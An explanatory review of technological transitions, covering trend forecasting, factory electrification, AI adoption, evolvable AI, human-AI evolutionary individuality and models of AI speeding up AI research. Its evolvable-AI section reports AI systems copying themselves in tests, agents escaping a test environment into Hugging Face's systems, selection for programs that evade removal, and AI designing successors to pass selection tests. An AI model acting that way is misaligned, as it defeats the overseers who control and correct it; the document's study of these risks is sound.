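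A commenter on Sempere's post objected to the whole exercise because progress can look continuous to a few specialists tracking an obscure number and still surprise everyone else. The commenter asked whether progress in large ships was continuous for the Aztecs. This is a good objection to taking comfort from smooth graphs, but a weaker one to forecasting, because a forecaster can choose to watch the obscure number.

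A lasting change in the rate of progress may matter more to a transition than a jump does. After the printing press, the doubling time of European book production fell from 104 years to 43, although Grace found no clear jump in the number of books. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change of rate, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds up, a jump would be evidence that more fast progress will follow.

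### Testing forecasts on the past

Most technologies go most years without a jump, so a forecaster might simply extend the trend. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2016) tested this on the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels and milk.

They used a random walk with drift, in which the logarithm of each year's cost equals the logarithm of the previous year's cost plus an average yearly change (the drift) and a random shock. Suppose solar panels usually get 10% cheaper each year, but a shortage raises the price. In a random walk, the usual 10% decline resumes from the higher price, so shocks accumulate. If costs instead followed a fixed line with noise around it, the price would drop back to the line once the shortage ended.

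A forecaster also has to estimate the drift from a limited number of past years. Putting the two problems together, the average squared error, measured in units of the estimated variance of a single year's shock, is

(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

Here τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the drift. The first term in the second bracket comes from accumulating shocks. The second term grows faster because any error in the estimated drift is repeated every year. The table shows the formula's results for solar panels, whose yearly shocks had a standard deviation of 0.15 on a natural-log scale.

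| Years ahead | Typical error, using 5 past changes | Typical error, using 33 past changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Factor of 1.3 | Factor of 1.2 |
| 10 | Factor of 3.2 | Factor of 1.7 |
| 20 | Factor of 8.3 | Factor of 2.4 |

At solar's average rate, costs fall by a factor of about 7 in 20 years. If that forecast is based on five years of data, the likely error is larger than the predicted change, but with 33 years of data at least the direction is fairly safe. Real errors tend to be somewhat larger, because good and bad years often come in runs. Farmer and Lafond adjusted the model for this and put the chance that solar modules would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013 at about 5%.

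To test the model, they took each possible past year, estimated the drift from the five most recent changes, and forecast the years that followed. The errors grew with the horizon much as the model predicted. This test is far harder than fitting a curve to a whole record, because the fitted curve has already used the years it is supposed to predict. Korotayev's close fits to milestone lists used the whole record, while Roodman tested his model of world output on years that had not been used to fit it.

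Farmer and Lafond's study used hindsight in one step, the choice of technologies. They began with 66 and dropped 13 that had not clearly become cheaper over their full records, including crude oil and nuclear power, the latter of which became more expensive. A forecaster halfway through the record wouldn't have known which ones to drop. Of the 53 that remained, 39 are chemicals or metals, and the forecasts look at most 20 years ahead. The results are good evidence that a product that is getting cheaper will usually keep getting cheaper for a decade or two, but not evidence about when a new kind of product will appear.

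### Successive S-curves

A trend can outlast the S-curve of any one technology if a successor always takes over, as Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns assumes. For example, liners held the record for the fastest Atlantic crossing until 1919. A propeller-driven airliner reached 288 knots in 1945, and Concorde reached 1,035 knots in 1973.

If each new technology has a limit ten times as high as the last, and a new one takes over every 20 years, the trend as a whole grows by about 12% a year. If the next one takes 40 years to arrive, growth falls to about 6%, and if none arrives, growth stops. The trend so far isn't enough to predict which will happen, because that depends on a technology that may not exist yet.

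There are two reasons to expect a successor when a technology's progress slows: companies have more to gain from looking for one, and it may already exist in a form that is worse for most purposes. Sempere's example is the kind of transistor now used in computer chips, which was worse than its rivals for its first few years but much easier to shrink. But companies may find no successor, or none that people will pay for. An SR-71 spy plane crossed the Atlantic at 1,569 knots in 1974, a record that still stands. Concorde stopped flying in 2003, and today's airliners cross at about half its speed. The Egyptians raised the record for the tallest building from 13 metres to 146.5 in about a century of pyramid building, and nobody built anything taller until Lincoln Cathedral in 1311, nearly four thousand years later.

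Computing is Kurzweil's best example of one curve following another, but people study it partly because it kept improving. A fair count would also include technologies for which the sequence of curves ended.

### From capability to economic effect

A technology can also improve enormously before it does much for the economy. Paul David made this point about electric power in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), when economists were asking why computers had done so little for productivity. Around 1900, nearly two decades after the first power stations opened, electric motors supplied only about 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share took about two more decades to reach half, and by 1930 it was 80%, according to *Gains from factory electrification* (2025).

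In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned shafts that ran through the building, and belts carried power from the shafts to the machines. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how separate electric motors on individual machines eventually replaced this system, saving energy and raising output per worker. But the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* explains that owners couldn't get these benefits just by replacing the steam engine with an electric motor. They also had to spread the factory out and arrange the machines in the order of production.

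Much of the delay in electrifying factories occurred because owners already had steam factories that still worked. *The dynamo the computer and chatgpt* quotes David, who blames the "unprofitability of replacing still serviceable manufacturing plants". Suppose goods from a steam factory cost $100 each, including $30 for a building the owner has already paid for. A new electric factory could make them for $80 each, including the building. A new manufacturer would choose electricity, but the existing owner spends only $70 more per item by keeping the old factory, and so will wait until it wears out.

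Productivity growth then surged in the 1920s across nearly all of American manufacturing. David and Wright, in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, reject a purely technological explanation. Electricity's share of the surge is hard to establish because the census records of individual factories were destroyed. The case is still good evidence that a large gain in capability can take decades to have its main economic effect.

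### Will AI spread like electricity?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply this history to AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so the label doesn't mean that AI is unimportant. They distinguish between advances in AI methods, the products built on those methods, and the adoption of those products. They argue that adoption is limited by how quickly people and organisations can change. A hospital, for example, has to test a new tool, retrain its staff and settle who is responsible for mistakes. They therefore expect AI to transform the economy over decades, even if the methods improve quickly.

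Scott Alexander and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that people have taken up chatbots far faster than factories took up motors. Doctors and lawyers use them, often without waiting for their institutions to approve. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (Baciak, Cellucci and Falkowski, 2026) gives figures that support both sides. ChatGPT gained 100 million users in two months and had about 700 million weekly users by July 2025, but a report that year found that 95% of companies' AI pilot projects had no measurable return. Trying a tool is much easier than reorganising work around it, although early pilots are a poor guide to what companies will manage in ten years.

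Another reply is that the analogy with electric motors does not hold. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that companies would find it easy to adopt an AI that works like a remote colleague. Factory owners had to rebuild because motors worked best in a different kind of building. An AI that can read the same emails and use the same software as an employee would fit into an organisation designed for people. This would remove much of the delay David described, but companies would still need time to settle legal responsibility and build anything physical. AI companies could also use such systems in their own research without waiting for hospitals or banks to adopt them.

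In a joint article in late 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor and members of the AI Futures Project agreed that AI with strong, fully general abilities would not be a normal technology if companies developed and deployed it soon. The two sides still differ mainly over whether that will happen, a question the history of factories can't settle.

### Five eras of AI

Baciak and colleagues, two of whom work at a company called Ekta Inc., also try to find transitions within AI's own history. They borrow the idea of punctuated equilibrium from biology, where it means long periods of little change broken by short bursts. Their March 2026 paper divides the history of AI into five eras:

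| Era | Length (years) | Event at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1943–1956 | 13 | The Dartmouth Conference |
| 1956–1986 | 30 | Collapse of expert systems, which followed hand-written rules |
| 1986–2012 | 26 | AlexNet, a neural network, wins an image-recognition contest |
| 2012–2017 | 5 | The transformer |
| 2017 onwards | 9 so far | None yet |

They define each era by its dominant method of computing, and an era ends when an innovation makes that method secondary. The first two boundaries fit this definition poorly, since one is a meeting and the other a commercial failure. AlexNet fits better, but it was not an unusual jump in performance. AI Impacts found that its error rate was less than ten years ahead of the trend, although that trend covered only two years of contests. The boundary marks a change in researchers' methods, which is a reasonable way to divide a history but doesn't measure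 how much AI improved.

Baciak and colleagues also propose a numerical test based on entropy, a measure of how evenly use is spread across different AI systems. The test detects a transition when entropy rises faster than some threshold, which they leave to future work to set. The test would also miss some obvious transitions. If ten systems each have a tenth of the market and one of them then takes 91%, entropy falls from 2.3 to 0.5, so the test detects no transition.

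They call the growing frequency of transitions the defining sign of punctuated equilibrium in AI, citing gaps of decades between early eras and of only a few years recently. But the recent gaps are between "epochs" beginning in 2017, 2020, 2022 and 2024, and they divide only the current era into epochs. The second era lasted more than twice as long as the first, and the current era has already outlasted the one before it.

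## Evolutionary biologists on AI as a new transition

The five eras of AI only borrow a pattern from biology, but some evolutionary biologists have asked whether AI could go through a transition by the standards they apply to living things. Szathmáry and two colleagues warn that AI systems may begin to evolve on their own and compete with people. Another biologist, Paul Rainey, thinks people and AI could become a single evolving unit.

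### When software can evolve

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry published their warning in *Evolvable AI* in April 2026. Szathmáry compiled the 1995 list of major transitions with Maynard Smith, Viktor Müller studies how viruses evolve, and Luc Steels is an AI researcher. They call an AI system evolvable if its components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. This requires that copies differ, that their descendants inherit the differences, and that the differences affect how many further copies are made.

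Suppose people can download an AI assistant, adjust it and share their own versions. If users recommend a version that flatters them, flattery will become more common among the copies in use, even if nobody intended it. Müller and colleagues propose treating such variants of a model as genetic material.

In what they call a breeder scenario, people decide what counts as success and which variants to copy. Programmers have done this since the 1960s with genetic algorithms, which repeatedly vary a set of candidate solutions and keep the best. In an ecosystem scenario, nobody chooses, and whatever copies itself well becomes common. One example is Tierra, a simulated world in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Parasites, and parasites of those parasites, evolved there without anyone selecting for them.

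AI might evolve faster than animals do. Bacteria can acquire a gene for antibiotic resistance from an unrelated lineage instead of waiting for the right mutation. According to Müller and colleagues, as reported in Open Forum's *The evolution of AI*, a language model could do something similar by predicting which function it needs, then finding and incorporating code that performs it. AI systems could also pass on what they learn, because a copy of a trained program keeps the training.

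Müller and colleagues also expect attempts to control AI to become less effective by favouring programs that evade them. According to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a statement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, any imperfect control over reproduction selects most strongly for ways to escape it. Suppose ten of 10,000 copies of an unwanted program carry a change that hides them from removal software. If the software deletes 99% of the others, about 100 visible copies and ten hidden ones survive, so the hidden share rises from 0.1% to about 9%. A second round leaves about one visible copy and ten hidden ones. Antibiotics select for resistant bacteria in the same way, but only if resistant variants exist and their descendants inherit the resistance.

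Müller and colleagues suggest that evolvable AI could be a major transition, a "Life 2.0", because evolution would act on new units in a new material. This would fit the 1995 idea of a transition as a change in how hereditary information is stored and passed on, since computer files would carry that information instead of DNA. It would not count under Okasha's narrower definition, because a program that starts copying itself has not become part of a larger whole.

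In the institute's statement, Szathmáry warns of a transition in which AI "will replace or at least dominate humans". The argument for this is ecological. AI and people use some of the same resources, such as electricity, so an efficient self-copying system would sooner or later divert some that people need. The theory of major transitions gives no reason to expect such an outcome, because bacteria have survived every transition on his list.

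### Breeding and going feral

The philosopher Maarten Boudry accepts that uncontrolled natural selection could make AI selfish, but he doesn't think AI is close to evolving that way. He set out his objections in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* and later condensed them into a commentary, published in July 2026 with a reply from Müller and colleagues. He regards present AI systems as domesticated, because people control their reproduction and mostly want them to be helpful and obedient. By the same test, Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* classes house cats as only partly domesticated, since most roam and choose their own mates.

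The two sides disagree about the Darwin Gödel Machine, an experimental system in which AI agents modify their own code. It picks an agent from an archive, uses a language model to write a new version, and tests that version on programming problems. Müller and colleagues think such work is moving towards the ecosystem scenario. Boudry replies that people chose the problems and so still decide which agents succeed.

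He is right about selection, but the agents have more influence over their descendants than farm animals do. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) describes a similar division of control, in which people decide which systems get computing power and the programs determine what their successors are like. Unlike a dog, which can't design its puppies to win dog shows, an AI that writes its successor could design it to do well on the tests people use to select AIs.

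That becomes a problem if the tests measure the wrong thing. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, modelled agents that generate variants of themselves and keep the highest-scoring ones. When the scoring target was wrong, generating more variants only made the agents reach the wrong behaviour sooner, even as their measured performance improved. Human control over selection is therefore not enough for safety, although this failure comes from breeding AI for the wrong target, not from AI going feral.

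Müller and colleagues also doubt that domestication is a reassuring precedent. Breeding cows for tastier milk doesn't make them harder to keep in a field, but selecting AI for greater intelligence could make it better at evading control. Boudry answers that chess programs have improved for decades and now far surpass the best human players without becoming any harder to control. Chess is a poor test of this because a chess program can only choose moves, while an AI that can write software and persuade people has skills that would help it escape. Boudry argues more convincingly that having these skills doesn't give a system any drive to use them.

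Another disagreement is about AI models that anyone can download and modify. Müller and colleagues say that this looks more like ecology than husbandry, because many different users, including attackers, select for different traits. Boudry compares it to medieval farming, in which thousands of people bred crops without a central plan. He argues that if criminals breed software for attacks, the harm still comes from human intentions. The distinction affects the forecast because software that depends on people to choose and copy it will stop evolving if they stop, whereas a feral population would keep evolving.

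Boudry thinks it plausible that some AI systems will eventually go feral, by accident or deliberate release. He expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has gone on for decades without a truly catastrophic outcome. He also notes that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. The comparison with parasites is reasonable while AI needs people to run power stations and make chips. It would be much weaker for AI that didn't need people, because such AI would be more like a competitor, and competitors can drive one another to extinction. Boudry acknowledges that humans helped exterminate many large animals, but he expects domesticated AI to help people fight the feral kind.

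### Possible, but how near?

Both sides therefore accept that AI could evolve outside human control, and they disagree mainly about how close this is. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, point out that some AI systems have already copied themselves in tests without explicit instructions. They acknowledge that this ability did not evolve, but say it could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin. For that to happen, the copies would also have to survive, differ and pass on their differences over many generations.

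A reader of a later article by Boudry pointed to a July 2026 incident in which AI agents running on OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The incident is good evidence that containment can fail, but weak evidence that escaped agents could sustain a population.

The reply also argues that breeders may miss rare disasters because they can test only what a complex AI does, not everything it might do. Suppose a system fails dangerously once in a million uses. A developer who tests it 10,000 times has only about a 1% chance of seeing a failure, but a billion uses would produce about a thousand failures. Boudry responds in *What Does AI Want?* that dog breeders also selected for visible traits for millennia without understanding genetics. But a badly behaved dog can do only limited damage and can't quickly make thousands of copies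 of itself.

Müller and colleagues rely most on the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for delaying cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible harm. Because the possible harms include the collapse of society, they want policy to address the worst outcomes within the range of expert opinion. Boudry objects that precaution can also do harm, and blames excessive caution about nuclear power for tens of thousands of early deaths from fossil-fuel pollution. But he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents, so the dispute matters less for policy than its tone suggests.

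Precaution can justify acting against an unlikely danger, but it is not evidence that the danger is likely or near. On timing, Müller and colleagues appeal to an "intuition" shared by several experts, but they concede that any speculation about the timescale calls for restraint.

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose replacing some of this intuition with measurement. They say regulators should ask of any AI system, "Can this system become a lineage?" They list five properties to assess, and the table below applies them to Tierra and the Darwin Gödel Machine.

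| Property | Tierra | Darwin Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Makes copies without human help | Yes | Only as part of the experiment |
| Descendants inherit changes | Yes | Yes |
| Source of variation | Random mutation | A language model that rewrites code |
| Source of selection | Competition for memory and processing time | Scores on tests that people chose |
| Access to the outside world | None | Limited by the experimenters |

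Tierra already has uncontrolled selection, but its programs are too simple and isolated to threaten anyone. The Darwin Gödel Machine has much more capable agents, but people control which ones survive. A system that combined capable agents, inherited changes, uncontrolled selection and access to outside computers would be much closer to what Müller and colleagues fear.

Rana and Singh propose that developers keep records of each system's ancestry and observe firm limits, such as not letting AI obtain cloud computing on its own. They don't specify how much inherited change, or how many generations, should trigger tighter controls. Until someone sets those thresholds, people can't use them to settle disagreements about how near the danger is.

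### People and AI as one individual

Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, addresses how groups became units of selection in past transitions. Natural selection can shape a group as a unit only if groups reproduce and their offspring resemble them, but group reproduction is complicated enough to need an evolutionary explanation. Rainey argues that a group's surroundings can supply both properties at first, which he calls ecological scaffolding.

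He illustrates it with an experiment on bacteria that glowed either red or green. Researchers put mixed communities of the two into 60 small wells. Every 48 hours, they kept the 30 communities closest to equal proportions and used each to start two new ones. After 35 rounds, the communities still contained both colors. When the researchers instead chose which communities to keep at random, the faster-growing green bacteria took over every one. The red and green cells could not reproduce together, but the rules of the experiment made each community reproduce as a unit. In theoretical models of such communities, the partners can evolve interactions that keep their offspring communities similar even after the outside rules end.

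Rainey argues that a law or custom could do the same for people and AI. Suppose every child had to receive a device containing what the parents' AI had learned from them. Families would then differ in their combinations of genes and AI, children would inherit both, and combinations that led to more children would spread. Rainey calls such transitions "imminently realizable", since parents already hand down phones and the apps on them.

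In *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, Rainey and Hochberg (2025) suggest that people could become parts of a larger individual coordinated by AI, a change they compare to the origin of the eukaryotic cell. They also warn that it is difficult to predict whether such a transition would be beneficial, according to the Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025).

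Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, sets out the conditions more precisely. The human–AI combination has to vary and reproduce as a whole, and its offspring have to inherit its organisation. "Autogenic" means that one of the components arose within the lineage, as AI arose among people, instead of joining it from outside. A lineage can produce a new evolving population from within, as happened when cells from one Tasmanian devil's tumour spread to other devils and continued to evolve as a separate lineage. Those cells became parasites, but Rainey thinks an internally produced lineage could instead become part of its host's reproduction.

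He considers three routes for AI. In the one closest to the present, AI systems do not reproduce, but they influence how people live and perhaps who has children. Companies update the systems and keep the improvements, much as if the systems inherited acquired traits. This could change the direction of human evolution, but the combination of people and AI has no offspring, so it is not a full evolutionary individual.

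In another route, AI systems reproduce and evolve separately, as Müller and colleagues expect, and then form lasting partnerships with people. This route most resembles the origin of the eukaryotic cell. It would also bring the same risk of conflict, because what helps an AI lineage spread may not help its human partners. Schönfeldt writes in *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations* that it remains unclear how people and replicating AI lineages could enter such a process.

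Rainey thinks the clearest candidate for a new transition is AI that parents pass to their children. A reliable rule for copying the AI would be enough, so no one would need to build it into human eggs or sperm. Once children inherited the combination of human and AI, selection could make each more dependent on the other.

Present AI fits this route poorly. Rainey notes that people and their gut microbes would evolve as a unit if mothers passed on their microbes at birth and no others arrived later. AI lacks such stable inheritance because a few companies supply most models and regularly replace them. If two families set up their AI assistants differently but the same new model soon replaces both, little of the difference will reach their children, even if the children inherit their parents' phones.

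Selection on families would also be slow. If people with a particular kind of inherited AI made up 1% of the population and had 10% more children than everyone else, they would need about 48 generations, or roughly 1,200 years, to become half the population. "Imminently realizable" can therefore describe only the start of such a transition, when a society adopts the rules.

Businesses could change faster. They compete, but they don't ordinarily produce offspring that inherit their organisation. In his 2026 paper, Rainey suggests that they could do so if a company's routines, knowledge and training methods were all held in a portable AI system. Copies of the system could recruit new staff and set up similar companies elsewhere, and the market would then favour the systems that produced the most successful descendants. Staff might keep their jobs only if they followed the AI's decisions. Rainey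 compares them to mitochondria, which are essential but no longer independent.

### Generations instead of dates

Müller and colleagues ask whether the conditions for natural selection are coming together, and Rainey asks what would allow people and AI to reproduce as a unit. If they are right, AI could help cause another biological transition, but neither proposal extends a trend from past transitions or gives a rate or a date.

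Lo and Zhao model how fast AI might evolve, but they measure the time to adapt in generations, so their model doesn't give a date by itself. They compare natural selection alone with evolution in which individuals also pass on what they learn, and with agents that search for their own improvements. Suppose one action succeeds in 90% of generations, and one individual in a million belongs to a type that takes it 90% of the time, while the rest take it half the time. By their formula, natural selection alone needs about 38 generations to make the better type half the population, or about 56 if that type starts as one individual in a billion.

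Inherited learning removes this dependence on how rare the best behaviour is at first, and self-directed search is faster still if learning is effective enough. But 38 generations would take about five weeks if each lasted a day and 19 years if each lasted six months, so a forecaster would need to know how long a generation lasts, as well as when the process will start.

A transition in the biological sense need not involve superintelligence. Müller and colleagues point out that the rabies virus, which has no intelligence, manipulates the mammals it infects. *Robot Evolution* similarly argues that evolving robots could do serious harm with no more than an animal's intelligence. Rainey's proposal doesn't require superintelligence either. *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* (Shi, 2026) adds that even if people and AI became one evolutionary individual, they would need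 further organisation to become a single thinking individual. Conversely, a superintelligent AI that never reproduced or became part of a reproducing whole could transform society without a transition in individuality.

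## Models and measurements of AI speeding up AI research

AI can speed up its own development by doing research, without having to reproduce. If companies can turn extra output into more artificial researchers, AI could restart the feedback between output and ideas that Kremer's model describes and that falling birth rates stopped.

Good wrote in 1965 that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once a machine could design better machines. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that one may not follow. Each improvement can make the next one harder to find, so a machine that designs its own successors might produce smaller and smaller gains.

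### The research equation

Economists often describe research with an equation of this form:

rate of improvement = c × E^p × A^q

Here A is the current level of technology, E is research effort and c is a constant. The exponent p measures how much extra effort helps. If p is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If p is lower, they make less than twice as much because they partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent q measures how past progress affects new progress. If q is 1, a team of fixed size improves the technology by the same percentage every year. If q is lower, that percentage shrinks as the easier ideas run out.

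Suppose AI does all the research, and the effort it supplies, E, is proportional to its own level, A. For example, software that needs half as much computing power lets a company run twice as many artificial researchers on the same chips. The rate of improvement is then proportional to A^(p+q). Dividing by A gives the percentage growth rate, which is proportional to A^(p+q−1). As A increases, this percentage rate rises if p + q is above 1, stays constant if it equals 1 (exponential growth), and falls if it is below 1.

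Researchers usually combine the two exponents into one number, r = p/(1 − q), which they call the returns to research. If q is below 1, r is above 1 exactly when p + q is above 1.

In most fields r seems to be well below 1. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) found that fields such as computer hardware, agriculture and drug development needed more and more research effort to sustain the same rate of progress. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) takes from that work an r of about 0.32 for the productivity of the American economy. At that value, research effort has to grow by about 3% a year for productivity to grow by 1% a year.

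AI research may have a higher r. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses estimates that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made in 2025 for three subfields of AI, with central values of r between 1.2 and 1.9. Averaging across the subfields gives a p of 1.40 and a q of −0.01. The table compares these values with a field where r is 0.32, assuming p is 1 there. Both columns start with a doubling time of 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how quickly better software alone doubles the efficiency of AI training.

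| | AI research, average estimates | A field with r = 0.32 |
|---|---|---|
| p + q | 1.39 | −1.1 |
| First doubling | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Second doubling | 3.4 months | 20 months |
| Third doubling | 2.6 months | 7 years |
| Fourth doubling | 2.0 months | 31 years |

In the AI column, each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. After about 17 months, progress is ten times as fast, so what would have taken a year at the original pace takes about five weeks. The infinitely many doublings that remain would all fit into roughly two more months. AI also does all the research in the other column, but progress there nearly stops.

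The estimates in the AI column are less certain than they look. The 90% intervals for two of the three subfields extend below 1, one of them down to 0.38. The p of 1.40 is also odd. It implies that doubling the number of researchers multiplies progress by about 2.6, yet Chan and colleagues warn that extra researchers may duplicate each other's work. With the same r but a p of 1, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months instead of 17. That would still be very fast, so r matters far more here than p.

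Estimates of r from past data may be too high. Computing power grew very fast in the same years, and some software improvements work well only at large scale. The transformer, for example, brings much larger gains with a lot of computing power than with a little. Crediting such gains to researchers alone makes the estimate too high for a world with a fixed supply of chips. Ho and Whitfill also had to measure research effort by counting the people who published in each field, which could bias r in either direction.

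The value of r could also be higher. Most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after a model's main training. And if no number of mediocre researchers can replace one genius, smarter AI would add more to research effort than the equation implies.

### When chips or time run short

The calculation above counts only the thinking involved in research, but AI researchers also need computing power for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to final training runs. Most of the rest went to experiments.

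Suppose thinking and experiments matter equally, so that research effort is the square root of the number of artificial researchers times the square root of the number of chips. If the number of chips is fixed, a hundred times as many researchers produce only ten times as much effort. The square root halves the effective p from 1.40 to 0.70, and p + q falls to 0.69. Growth then slows, even with the favourable estimates. It accelerates only if thinking has more than about 72% of the weight. In the extreme case where every researcher needs a fixed number of chips, extra researchers without chips contribute nothing.

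Nobody knows which of these cases is closest to the truth. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how well AI companies can replace experiments with more researchers, but their results were inconclusive. According to Chan and colleagues, much depends on whether useful experiments must grow along with the largest models. If they must, the limited data suggest that software improvements alone can't cause an explosion. But researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small experiments, and a huge artificial workforce might get better at this.

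Time is another constraint. Training a leading model can take three months or more, and the third doubling in the table's AI column already takes less than that. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that growth can't reach infinity at a finite date unless the time each cycle of the feedback loop takes shrinks rapidly towards zero.

This doesn't rule out extremely fast growth. Suppose each round takes three months, and the first round multiplies AI's capability by two, the second by four, the third by eight, and so on. AI would be 1,024 times as capable after one year and about 69 billion times as capable after two. This is much faster than exponential growth, but capability would still be finite at every date, so there would be no singularity. Companies could also shorten the rounds by improving an existing model instead of training a new one, though it is unclear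 how far that can go.

AI may also be better at some parts of research than others. Suppose training a model involves two processes that cost $50 million each, and AI makes one of them a hundred times cheaper. The total cost falls from $100 million to $50.5 million, less than a twofold improvement. Cunningham and colleagues expect such cases to produce "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates until the part that AI can't improve accounts for most of the cost. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) make a related point by comparing an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples. Many observers think that agents have so far made only the easier improvements, and rapid progress on those is weak evidence about how fast anyone can make the harder ones.

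### Models of the whole economy

The requirement for acceleration is much easier to meet if AI does most jobs and not just AI research. Erdil and Besiroglu use a model in which output is A × K^β. K is the stock of capital, including the computers that run AI workers, and β measures how much output rises when K grows. The economy can now reinvest its output in both better technology and more capital, and growth accelerates if

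r + β > 1

If doubling every machine and every AI worker doubles output, β is 1, and growth accelerates with any positive r. With an r of 0.32, growth accelerates as long as β is above 0.68. So although an r of 0.32 is too low for an explosion in software, it can be high enough for one in the economy, because adding machines and AI workers makes up for ideas getting harder to find.

Erdil and Besiroglu also get very fast growth from a model with no new technology. They estimate that the hardware for one AI worker would cost about $15,000, based on the price of chips and a best guess of how much computing the human brain does. At that price, an economy that saved at least 20% of its output could add AI workers and other capital fast enough to raise output by more than 30% a year. The calculation makes the large assumption that AI software can match the efficiency of the human brain.

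Steady exponential growth requires the relevant sum of exponents to equal exactly 1, while any sum above 1 gives accelerating growth. Where exponents are concerned, the common objection that models of accelerating growth rest on knife-edge assumptions, meaning that a tiny change in one number would completely change the forecast, therefore applies better to models of steady growth.

The objection is stronger when applied to automation. Erdil and Besiroglu discuss a model by the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones in which growth stays limited even though machines do nearly everything, because some essential tasks still depend on people. In such a model, automating all tasks can produce vastly more growth than automating 99% of them. Explosive growth then depends on whether any essential task still needs people, and economic theory can't settle that.

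Tom Davidson's 2021 report *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* tentatively estimated a 30% probability that economic growth would exceed 30% a year this century. Erdil and Besiroglu describe this estimate as conditional on sufficiently advanced AI. They put the odds of both widespread automation and explosive growth by 2100 at about even, but advise against much confidence in that figure because it requires applying economic models to growth rates far outside the range in which anyone has tested them. Regulation could also prevent explosive growth, although they think this would generally take lasting cooperation among governments worldwide.

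### Measuring how fast AI improves

If AI were already speeding up AI research, AI should be improving faster than the growth in chips and researchers can explain. The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single Capabilities Index, so that models can be compared even if they were given different tests. Epoch found in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at about 15 points a year. A September 2026 update put the rate at 14 points a year, so progress sped up once and has been steady since.

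Growth in ordinary inputs seems enough to explain that rate. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that the index rises by about 6.5 points whenever effective computing power, which counts both chips and better algorithms, grows by a factor of 2.7. A rise of 15 points a year would then require effective computing power to grow about tenfold each year. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), reaches about the same figure from the inputs. It multiplies yearly gains of 1.5 times from better hardware, 2.5 times from higher spending and 3 times from better algorithms to get 11.25, which it rounds down to 10.

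Both calculations draw partly on Epoch's work, which makes their match a weaker test. AI may also have caused some of the threefold gain in algorithms. But the index shows no sign so far that AI has pushed progress above what these inputs would produce.

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks these systems can do. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. Chan and colleagues report that the horizon doubled about every seven months at first and has doubled about every three months since 2024. They say that if the recent trend continued, AI would be able to do months-long research projects by mid-2028.

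METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and the best models reached that limit in the spring of 2026. Getting from 16 hours to 500, or about three months of full-time work, requires five doublings, which take 15 months at the recent rate and 35 at the older one. The tests can no longer show which rate applies. Success on a test also doesn't always make AI useful in practice. OpenAI's GPT-6, for example, still fails some of the company's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

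### How much of the research AI already does

Scores and time horizons measure what AI can do, not how much it contributes. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff went from copying short pieces of code out of chatbots to using agents that write entire files. According to Chan and colleagues, AI's share of the code that Anthropic approved rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

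These are large changes in how people work, but Anthropic measured them itself and used its own models to rate the work. AI's share of the work also doesn't directly measure how much it speeds up research. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, projects would finish only about 1.35 times as fast. AI could also do work that nobody would otherwise have bothered to do, which would raise its share but add little to progress.

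Estimates of the speed-up vary widely. Technical workers in a METR survey in early 2026 reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic's staff reported a roughly fourfold gain from Claude Mythos Preview. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They cite a 2025 study in which experienced programmers were less productive with AI than without it.

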